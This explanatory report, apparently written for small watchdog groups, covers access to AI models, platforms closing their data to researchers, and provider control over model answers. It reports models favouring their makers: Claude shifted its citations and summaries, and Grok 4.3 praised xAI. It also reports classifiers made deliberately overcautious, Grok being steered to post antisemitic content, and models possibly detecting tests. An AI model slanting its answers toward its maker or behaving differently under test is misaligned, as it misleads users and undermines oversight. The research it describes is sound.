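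| New Anthropic frontier models, November 2026 | Anthropic's choice | No general release for now, but current models remain |
| OpenAI's Codex, March 2023 | Commercial change | Three days' notice of closure |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, December 2026 | Commercial change | Price doubled |

### Selected partners first

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that, at the government's request, the company would start with a small group of trusted partners and tell the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration approved customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process wasn't quite what the company thought best. OpenAI released the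 model more widely in July.

Google chose a similar order for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, the model went first to a group of cyber defenders, trusted partners were to follow through Google's Fairwind Program, and Google took part in voluntary government testing. Google gave no date for public access at that point, but opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers on 10 November.

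Anthropic has kept Mythos restricted for longer. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered the model only to vetted specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and at first only to US organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an application programme for each field, neither of them meant for newsrooms or watchdogs. An investigative group with a security specialist might qualify for the cybersecurity programme, but a group that only wanted better help with lobbying records would not.

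The same announcement shows how the law can change who gets access. European rules require Anthropic to put an invisible statistical watermark in text written by its newer models, and to offer a way of detecting it. The detector is in a private preview, but the law requires that media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and EU civil society groups be eligible for it. Watchdogs therefore have a way to seek access to the detector that they don't have for Mythos.

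### The safety case for restricted release

Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's June account. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can start searching for weaknesses before hospitals, banks and power companies have fixed them. Releasing it to defenders first gives them time to look for and fix those weaknesses.

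Releasing the model with safeguards may not be enough, because the safeguards are imperfect. Before the launch, the US and British governments, outside firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's protections. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic expects somebody eventually will. To compensate, it makes the classifiers overcautious, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. A limited release also gives the company more time to find gaps in the safeguards.

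A provider can restrict dangerous abilities without withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should summarise a lobbying report equally well, because the task has little to do with dangerous abilities such as hacking a power grid. The restrictions affect watchdogs more when their work is technical. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but sends penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its defences) to a weaker Opus model. It also sends questions about life sciences research to Opus, so a group checking a drug company's claims may not always get the model it is paying for. Anthropic's newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than the ones Fable 5 launched with.

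The stronger objection is that some companies get a model before the public gets any version of it. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to selected partners in April, two months before it released Fable 5. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all Glasswing partners, and they are also large companies that a lobbying monitor would want to watch. For those two months, they had a more capable model than the monitor could use. Anthropic released it for security work, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a partner used it for lobbying. Still, a head start of a few weeks or months is easier to justify than a permanent one.

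On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved, so the wait for new models is now open-ended. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also put off training its next model from November to January and might delay further. No particular incident prompted the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies build it, and that they must "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

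During the pause, Anthropic's customers keep access to Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and its other current models, so a lobbying monitor that already works will keep working just as well. But its owners can't plan around the next model, because Anthropic has given no date for it.

### Regional bans and retired models

Some people never get access because of where they live. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places it does not serve. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. It argued that authorities in those regions could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The ownership rule should matter little to charities, which usually have no owners. A regional ban, however, shuts out independent reporters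 as well as the state-owned companies they investigate.

Every hosted model is also eventually retired. OpenAI gave users of text-davinci-003, an early language model, about six months' warning before retiring it in January 2024. In March 2023, it gave only three days' notice that it would close Codex, a model for writing computer code. Researchers whose experiments relied on Codex protested, and because they were numerous and vocal, OpenAI agreed to keep it available to them through a special programme. Three people running a newsletter could not apply that kind of pressure.

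Retirement is predictable enough to plan for, but each replacement takes time. The group has to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, then repeat its accuracy test on the new one. It also can no longer rerun last year's work if a lobbyist disputes the findings.

Smaller technical changes can also break a tool. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, because people had used this for distillation. Existing accounts were exempt, but the change will apply to everyone with future models. Anthropic expects it to affect the software of a small number of customers.

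### Prices and limits

Gemini 4 Carbon's price doubled on 1 December, three weeks after its general release. Google charges for the model by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the opening price as $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. Google presented this as an introductory rate and announced the increase in advance.

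If the lobbying monitor sends Carbon 20,000 filings a quarter, each 1,000 tokens long, and gets a 200-token answer to each, its quarterly bill rises from $80 to $160, which three volunteers could probably cover. The increase is much harder to absorb for Full Fact, which processes a third of a million sentences each weekday. If each sentence needed 200 input tokens, including instructions, and ten output tokens, the annual bill would rise from about $43,000 to $87,000. Full Fact avoids this cost by running its own small classifier. Both estimates are low because Carbon uses extra tokens to explore a problem and check its work.

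Prices can also fall. Anthropic kept Fable 5's basic rates of $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 but cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%. It estimates that a typical customer pays about 25% less overall. A monitor that sends the same long instructions with every filing would benefit, though the quarterly job above would still cost $400 at the basic rates, before any such saving.

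Subscribers face usage limits as well as prices. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic planned to let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, then charge extra. After complaints, it extended full access until 12 July. A reporter who relies on a monthly subscription may therefore lose a model during an investigation even if the API does not change.

### Data retention and confidential sources

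Anthropic required customers who used Fable 5 to let it keep everything they sent to the model, and everything the model wrote back, for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, for Fable 5 traffic, this requirement overrode zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept nothing, and that customers could not opt out. Businesses with those agreements could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

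Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations for security, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question until one gets through, and a system that immediately deletes each request can't detect the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

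This hardly matters for the lobbying monitor, whose filings are already public, but it matters for a newsroom with a leaked document. If a reporter pastes the document into Fable 5, a copy stays on a company's servers for a month, and a court may order the company to hand it over during that time. The classifiers could also flag the document, for example if it is about a cyberattack on a ministry. A stranger might then read it, and Anthropic might keep it for longer. The reporter may have promised the source that nobody outside the newsroom would see it.

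Many small groups never had zero retention, so the new rule did not change their situation. Anthropic already kept copies of their data whenever they used an ordinary Claude account.

Large customers objected, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic changed its policy in September. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. On Amazon's cloud, this option covers internal use until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement.

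Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care and law. It is an enterprise product, and a newsroom of five people may not qualify for it or have anyone to run the cloud account. The safest course for such a newsroom is to use hosted models for public records and keep source material off them.

### Identity checks

Anthropic's identity checks began before Fable 5, though they are sometimes linked to it. Anthropic started asking some consumers for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, and a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July formalized the practice, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Most users may never be asked. Anthropic may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of a check for abuse or legal compliance.

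An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises not to use them for training or marketing, but allows disclosure in response to valid legal demands. Verifying identity makes it harder for someone banned for fraud or hacking to return under another name.

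These checks could exclude people whom empowerment tools are meant to help. An organisation must supply a legal name, an address and a business registration number, but an informal tenants' association may not have a registration number. An individual needs a valid physical document, which a journalist in exile may be unable to renew. Someone who organises under a pseudonym for their own safety would have to trust both companies with their real name.

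A reporter can pass the check without identifying a source, as long as the source's name and documents stay out of the conversation. A whistle-blower who asks Claude directly for help with a complaint has less protection, because the account may hold both the complaint and a verified link to the person who wrote it.

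## What happened to watchdog tools when platforms closed their data?

Some tools stopped working, and researchers cancelled or suspended dozens of studies. In 2023 Twitter and Reddit began charging for data they had provided for free, and in 2024 Meta closed a monitoring tool that newsrooms and fact-checkers relied on. European law now requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers, but many newsrooms and small charities still can't get it.

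### Twitter's paywall

Twitter (now X) launched its API in 2006 and for most of the next 17 years let outsiders read posts through it for free. Politicians and journalists used the site heavily, which made it valuable to anyone studying them. By 2023, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). That February, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access.

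Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, and plans for large customers started at $42,000 a month, Joshua Benton reported in Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes* (2023). *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) notes that a plan in between offered a million tweets for $5,000 a month. The three people who monitor lobbying might also want to know what members of Congress post about data centres. If each of the 535 members posts ten times a day, the $100 plan would run out in under two days. The $5,000 plan would be large enough, but it costs $60,000 a year. By comparison, having Gemini 4 Carbon read a quarter's lobbying filings costs about $160.

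The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' access to data, warned that the prices would end at least 76 long-running tools, dashboards and code packages. Researchers had used free access to build public tools such as Botometer, which estimated whether software was running a Twitter account. Musk had cited Botometer when discussing the number of bots on the site. The communication researcher Josephine Lukito said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that it was effectively defunct by December 2023. Botometer could not run on an archive of old tweets because a bot detector needs an account's latest posts.

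Twitter interrupted an audit of whether it enforced its own advertising rules when it cut off the research team's access to its data. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that Twitter also withdrew the data field the team had used to identify advertisements. Nothing suggests that Twitter made these changes because of the audit.

The Coalition later surveyed 167 researchers. Dang reported for Reuters that they had cancelled 30 projects and moved 27 to other platforms, while 47 projects had stalled and 47 continued. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer, so these proportions may not be typical. About half the respondents worried about legal action. In July 2023, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that documented hate speech on the site, accusing it of scraping (copying web pages automatically).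 A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, after the survey.

Publication counts fell more slowly. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13%. They expect it to fall further, since much of the 2024 research probably used tweets collected before the paywall. In *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics*, Smith, Gould and Manley (2025) found a similar pattern among urban researchers.

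Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, counted papers at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. The share mentioning Twitter fell from 45.7% in 2012–2016 to 15.6% in 2026. The paywall on Twitter's data can't explain the whole drop, because researchers' interests also changed, and a third of the 2026 papers mention language models or generative AI. Few researchers have switched to the more open networks Mastodon and Bluesky, which were each mentioned in only three papers that year.

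### Reddit and Pushshift

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, announced new API terms in April 2023 to stop other companies from training AI on its users' posts, according to *Reddit Rehab* (2025). From July, a registered program could make 100 requests a minute for free, and apps that needed more paid $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Moderators relied on outside apps to run their forums, and on 12 June they closed almost 7,000 forums in protest (*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions*, 2025). Reddit gave moderation bots a limited free allowance but threatened to remove moderators who refused to reopen their forums (*Community Archetypes*, 2023).

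For researchers, the greater loss was Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit data. According to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), the archive held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019, which anyone could search or download. Reddit cut off Pushshift's supply of new data in May 2023 and later let approved moderators use the service again, but not researchers.

It is unclear how many studies this stopped, but research on Reddit grew overall, from 1.2% of ICWSM papers in 2012–2016 to 16.1% in 2026. Old copies of Pushshift and the free allowance may have helped. Official permission was harder to get. One American researcher told Mimizuka and colleagues that she applied when Reddit announced its programme in 2023 and never heard back. Another learned of his rejection only because a Reddit employee mentioned at a workshop that the company had made its decisions.

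### Meta closes CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. LAist reports that Facebook bought it in 2016 and let researchers and media partners use it for free. Facebook employees trained academics to use it, researcher Alice Marwick said in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch, had protested, according to Fortune's *Meta kills off misinformation tracking tool CrowdTangle despite pleas from researchers, journalists* (2024).

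In a survey that May, 88% of the 36 respondents said the closure would affect their work, Tech Policy Press reported. Fact-checkers in Central Europe had few tools besides CrowdTangle for finding false claims on social media in their own languages, according to *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), though they found that it put too much emphasis on viral posts.

Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle, the Meta Content Library, is open to universities and to nonprofits that have research as a main purpose or core activity. That rules out commercial newsrooms, and the nonprofit Bureau of Investigative Journalism did not know whether it would qualify, according to its article *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024). Meta directed news organisations to its own business analytics and to paid monitoring services, according to Nieman Lab.

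Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the critics "just wrong", Nieman Lab (2024) reported. He said Meta had designed the library to become more comprehensive than CrowdTangle, and that nonprofit election experts could apply for access. When Proof News and its partners compared the two tools for Columbia Journalism Review, the library had fewer features. It has since improved, but this doesn't help newsrooms that cannot use it.

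### Europe's right to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this voluntary sharing a legal duty. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) describes its two routes to data access, both of which are only for research into "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections.

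Paragraph 12 covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform, and researchers request it directly from the company. Researchers outside universities qualify if they work at a nonprofit body, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure.

Paragraph 4 covers data that the public can't see, such as users' reports of illegal content. A national regulator first vets the researchers and their project. They must belong to a research organisation, show that they need the data they request, and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, then asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

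On paper, a civil-society group can use either route, but it must do scientific research to apply under paragraph 4. Many groups don't qualify because they mainly campaign, advise victims or publish news. Those that do must still satisfy the platform. Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report, says that most applications require very secure storage, such as a computer with no internet connection, which most universities lack. LinkedIn asked one civil-society researcher about 40 questions. TikTok rejected him because he did not work at a university, although the law does not require that.

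For *Ctrl-F-Resist*, Steffen and Mihaljević (2026) interviewed 15 people at 12 German organisations that monitor the far right online. The organisations still did most of the work by hand because they had no suitable tools. Such groups are also chronically short of money and rarely benefit from the legal exemptions that help academics collect data.

### What approved researchers can see

Approved access to a platform's data does not guarantee complete data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared what users see with what approved researchers can retrieve. They set up two sockpuppets, which are accounts run by software to imitate ordinary users, and steered them towards political content. One scrolled through Instagram before the 2024 US presidential election and the other through TikTok around the 2025 German federal election. The two accounts recorded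 more than 4,000 posts in total, along with the metadata sent to the browser, such as labels and view counts. Bekavac and Mayer then looked for the same posts in each platform's official research tool.

| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Feed and election | Explore, United States, 2024 | For You, Germany, 2025 |
| Posts missing | About 50% | About 25% |
| Metadata fields missing | 58% | 83% |
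| Request limit | 1,000 a week | 1,000 a day |

The 50% figure for Instagram is out of date. It reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Under the latest rule, about 2.5% of the same posts would be missing.

On TikTok, much of the gap probably comes from posts that were no longer on the platform. By 4 March 2025, about 23% of the posts the sockpuppet had recorded were deleted or otherwise unavailable, although Bekavac and Mayer could not say how much each cause contributed. Political posts disappeared more often, with 54% still online compared with 79% of other posts. A false claim can therefore reach a million people and disappear before a researcher requests it. Neither tool includes live streams or Instagram's short-lived Stories.

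The metadata figures are rougher. The TikTok figure comes from an earlier audit, which found 32 fields in the research tool and 186 on the website in July 2023. For Instagram, Bekavac and Mayer compared the fields of a single post. Many of the missing fields may be useless for research, so the percentages probably overstate the loss. But some have names that suggest fact-checking labels or reduced distribution. Without those fields, a researcher who finds a false post can't tell whether Instagram limited its spread.

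Meta also caps comment collection at 500,000 a week. Each of the ten most discussed posts in the study had at least 240,000 comments, so collecting those on any three would exceed the limit. Even on small projects, researchers need Meta's written approval to link its data to outside data, so the lobbying monitor's owners would have to get permission to match senators' posts with lobbying filings.

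### Enforcement and the first applications

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers and over its paid blue ticks and advertising archive. X had set narrow eligibility rules and tight quotas, delayed its reviews and blocked scraping, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission concluded that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract.

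Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to get around another platform's terms. Given the conclusion on scraping, a European researcher who qualifies under the DSA could argue that X's ban doesn't bind them, but Anthropic would still decide whether to accept that argument.

In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. If it confirms the findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reports that Meta denies breaking the law. Seventeen days after the findings, Meta lowered its follower threshold to 100, though the timing may be a coincidence.

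TikTok's record on giving researchers data has improved. In a survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, 21 people said they had applied for TikTok's data. At that point, TikTok had rejected ten of them and accepted none. By July 2026, a tracker kept by the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German research initiative, showed that TikTok had approved 11 of 13 applications and X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their results to the tracker voluntarily, and its coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher.

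The route to non-public data started slowly. Between March and June 2024, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux asked the regulator in each of the 27 EU countries for statistics on illegal content and its removal (*Regulating pressing systemic risks*, 2025). Twenty-five regulators replied, but none supplied data. Many were waiting for the Commission's detailed rules, and others said that Wikipedia, the subject of 21 of the requests, was now the Dutch regulator's responsibility. Slovenia's regulator said it could not process a request in English. The regulators never passed the requests on to the platforms, so the study is evidence of official delay rather than corporate refusal.

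The European Commission published the missing rules in July 2025, and researchers could apply for data access from that October. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their team's rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the first day they could, and Ireland's regulator refused them on 19 February 2026 because they had failed five of seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, partly because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They also hadn't shown enough independence from commercial interests or adequate security.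 Nor had they justified the data and period they asked for, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that called for their universities' lawyers and security staff, which a three-person charity doesn't have. Applicants also have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform holds. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues call this a "standoff" in *The Great Data Standoff*. Platforms told the Commission in May that they were working on data catalogues, which should make this easier.

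### The platforms' reasons

Platforms have good reason to worry about privacy. Facebook restricted its API in 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of users through an academic's app. Even public posts can reveal a lot about someone when a stranger collects years of them. Meta and TikTok therefore make researchers delete posts that are no longer available. This rule protects ordinary users, such as teenagers who regret a post, but it also helps politicians who want their past statements forgotten.

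Despite their rejection, Goanta and Iamnitchi want strict safeguards for the most sensitive data. Secrecy is harder to justify when a researcher wants a minister's public statements. The civil-society researcher who applied to LinkedIn thought its security demands were excessive for public data. Bekavac and Mayer add that commercial scraping firms routinely collect richer data than academics are allowed to.

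The commercial argument for closing data is that posts are valuable property, especially now that AI companies train models on them. Reddit had a fair case for charging companies that wanted to build products with its posts. But it could charge them without refusing researchers, for example by giving nonprofits free access if they agreed not to train commercial models. Checking applicants would cost money, but the DSA already requires large platforms to check them. According to its preamble, a platform's commercial interests should not lead it to refuse data that approved research needs.

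### How far the comparison with AI models holds

People built public tools on Twitter's API and CrowdTangle, and the owners of those services then raised the price or shut them down. Twitter first planned to give about a week's notice. A company that hosts a model can also raise its price or withdraw it, and OpenAI gave three days' notice when it closed Codex. Mimizuka and colleagues use the phrase "independence by permission" for researchers who choose their own questions but need a platform's consent to answer them. The phrase also fits a watchdog that needs a provider's consent to use a model.

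The comparison fails because AI models are easier to replace than platform data. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, a group monitoring lobbying could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, test it and carry on. Botometer's owners had no such alternative, because no other company held Twitter's posts. A group can also download an open-weight model and use it for years, but a downloaded set of posts soon goes out of date.

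Model providers also have more reason than social networks to keep their interfaces open, because they earn money from API customers. Social networks mostly sell advertising and treated research as a side benefit. This difference makes a sudden closure less likely, but does little to prevent higher prices. But European researchers can invoke the DSA against a platform, while a model provider's usage policy gives its customers no comparable right.

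Some companies own both the data and a model. Bekavac and Mayer point out that platforms' own chatbots can read more public posts than approved researchers can. A reporter who wants to search X cheaply may therefore end up using Grok, a chatbot Musk also controls. A rival model might analyse the posts better, but the reporter would first have to obtain them.

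## Can a tool be neutral when the provider shapes the model's answers?

A tool's makers can reduce slant in its answers but can't rule it out, because most of what shapes a model's answers happens on the provider's side. Some slants are deliberate, as when someone at a company rewrites a chatbot's instructions, while others come unintentionally from the text the model learned from. Both kinds mislead readers, who can seldom tell from the answers alone which kind they are seeing.

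### Where a provider can change the answers

Suppose the lobbying monitor uses a hosted model to summarise a filing by the model's owner. The provider began shaping that summary when it chose the training data. Developers filter this text to remove junk, adult sites and personal details, using lists of banned words or a smaller model that scores each page. They could use the same methods to remove unflattering history. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) rates this as the most expensive and deepest form of control, since a model can't reproduce facts missing from its training data unless someone supplies them later. Facts can also be left out by accident. Western models omit some sensitive facts when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because censors had already shaped much of the text available in that language.

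In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, or another model judges them against written principles, and the developer trains the model to give the preferred kind. Whoever picks the judges or writes the principles influences the result. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their principles, so a tool's maker can read what each company intended, but the maker can't check how the training changed the model.

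A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Changing it takes minutes. In a company's own chatbot, the provider writes the prompt and users usually can't see it. Through an API, the tool's maker normally writes it, which is the maker's strongest control. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a test of one model on 50 short dilemmas about streets and public spaces. The model chose a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts drawn from a collection that community groups had written. Fifty cases are too few for a general rule, but a watchdog that finds a slant in its tool's answers should check its own prompt before blaming the provider.

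Filters are separate programs that block a request or an answer. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) studied them in Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini by asking about two 2024 elections in ten languages. They changed one element of a question at a time, such as "EU election" for "US election", to find what triggered a refusal. The code of Copilot's web page suggested that Microsoft had added a blocking layer for election questions in May 2024. The blocking was very inconsistent across languages, so whether a voter got an answer could depend on the language they asked in. Companies have a legitimate reason for such filters, since chatbots had been getting basic election facts wrong.

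Finally, the provider can update the model or route a request to a different one, as Anthropic openly did with some requests to Fable 5. If a provider did this without announcing it, a tool's maker could detect it only from a change in the answers.

| Point of control | What the tool's maker can see | What the maker can override |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing, unless the model is fully open | Gaps, by sending the missing facts with the request |
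| Preference training | Principles, if the provider publishes them | Some habits, through instructions |
| System prompt | Its own, and the provider's if published | Its own, completely |
| Filters | That a request failed, but rarely why | Nothing, short of changing models |
| Updates and routing | Announced changes and version names | The timing, if the provider offers fixed versions |

### What happened to Grok

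The best-documented cases of steering outside China involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, somebody changed its system prompt so that it ignored sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged the change (Finke and Casper, 2026, *Corporate Loyalty*), and xAI called it unauthorised (The Decoder, 2025).

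On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and the bot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement carried by IT-Online that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its checks and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Ball and Hackemann regard the episode as part of an effort to make Grok promote Musk's politics, while xAI says someone acted without permission. In both accounts, a person steered the model on purpose, but they differ on whether the company approved.

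The July incident looks more like an accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update on 7 July brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and that Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the old code. According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, rewriting the prompt could not fully offset what the model had learned in training.

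Also in July, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI explained that when someone asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what its maker had said. Willison (2025) found that the company had added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. The behaviour favoured the company's owner, but it may not have been intended.

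The May change was to the bot on X, so a tool that used Grok through the API with its own system prompt would probably have avoided it. That prompt would not have protected the tool from a slant acquired in training. Publishing prompts has the same limitation, since it lets outsiders inspect the instructions, which are the easiest part to change, but not what the model learned in training. Even that inspection is useful only if the published prompt is the one in use.

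### Do safety methods also help censors?

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values, relies on methods that serve whoever chooses the values. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and a government can use the same methods to make it refuse questions about a massacre. More precise filters and more reliable training therefore help with both. China already requires models to uphold state-approved values, and in the United States the Trump administration has pressed companies to drop instructions about diversity.

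All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a test to distinguish misuse from ordinary alignment. They count control over a model's answers as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it. A model trained to play down its owner's lobbying would meet the second condition.

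They still want alignment research to continue. They cite reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the help that criminals and terrorists could get from a model without safeguards. The stakes also rise as AI systems act with less supervision. They propose outside audits, more disclosure, competition between models and better public understanding of the risk.

Some libertarians would go further and stop the research. They might argue that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content, and that jailbreaks protect free inquiry much as VPNs do in a repressive country. Others think the danger is exaggerated, because governments can ban a model and democracies have laws against manipulation. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws work only where a state can enforce them, including against foreign models, and that in the United States the First Amendment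 might protect a company that slants its own model.

The argument that this research is dual-use is convincing, but it is less clear how much new research adds to the danger. Changing Grok's answers in May took only access to a text file, not an advanced technique. Better methods matter more to a censor who wants to suppress one subject without the clumsy side effects that exposed the changes to Grok.

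### Do models go easy on their own makers?

Some providers do shape their models' answers. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. Their 25 prompts included questions about whether a story was correct and how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models scored each answer for its language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance.

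Some AI models describe all companies more favourably than other models do, and some scandals are worse than others, so simply comparing scores would have been misleading. The statistical model accounts for both differences, then measures any extra favourability in an AI model's answers about its own maker. On the resulting scale, 0 means equal treatment, and 1 would mean that an AI model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company.

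| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

One of the most one-sided answers came from Grok 4.3, released after the events of 2025. When given a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's views and asked how the user should treat xAI as a result, it recommended no change and praised the company's transparency.

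The study can't show why this happens. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might do so unintentionally, for example by training on its employees' writing. A model might also develop the tendency by itself, which would be a failure of alignment. Anthropic's published principles could either reduce or increase this partiality. Under them, Claude should not put the company's interests first when helping users, but should also be careful about harming the company through its own actions. The newest models from all four partial companies were the least partial. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting tests.

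*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) looked for the same tendency in questions where the company should make no difference. In one test, a user thinking of investing in a named AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from each of six models for every company and wording. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

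In another test, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid one elsewhere asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the better-paid offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, scoring 60 out of 100 instead of 53. Each list of papers would look reasonable by itself. A lobbying monitor could mislead its readers in the same way, with accurate summaries that leave out different things for different companies.

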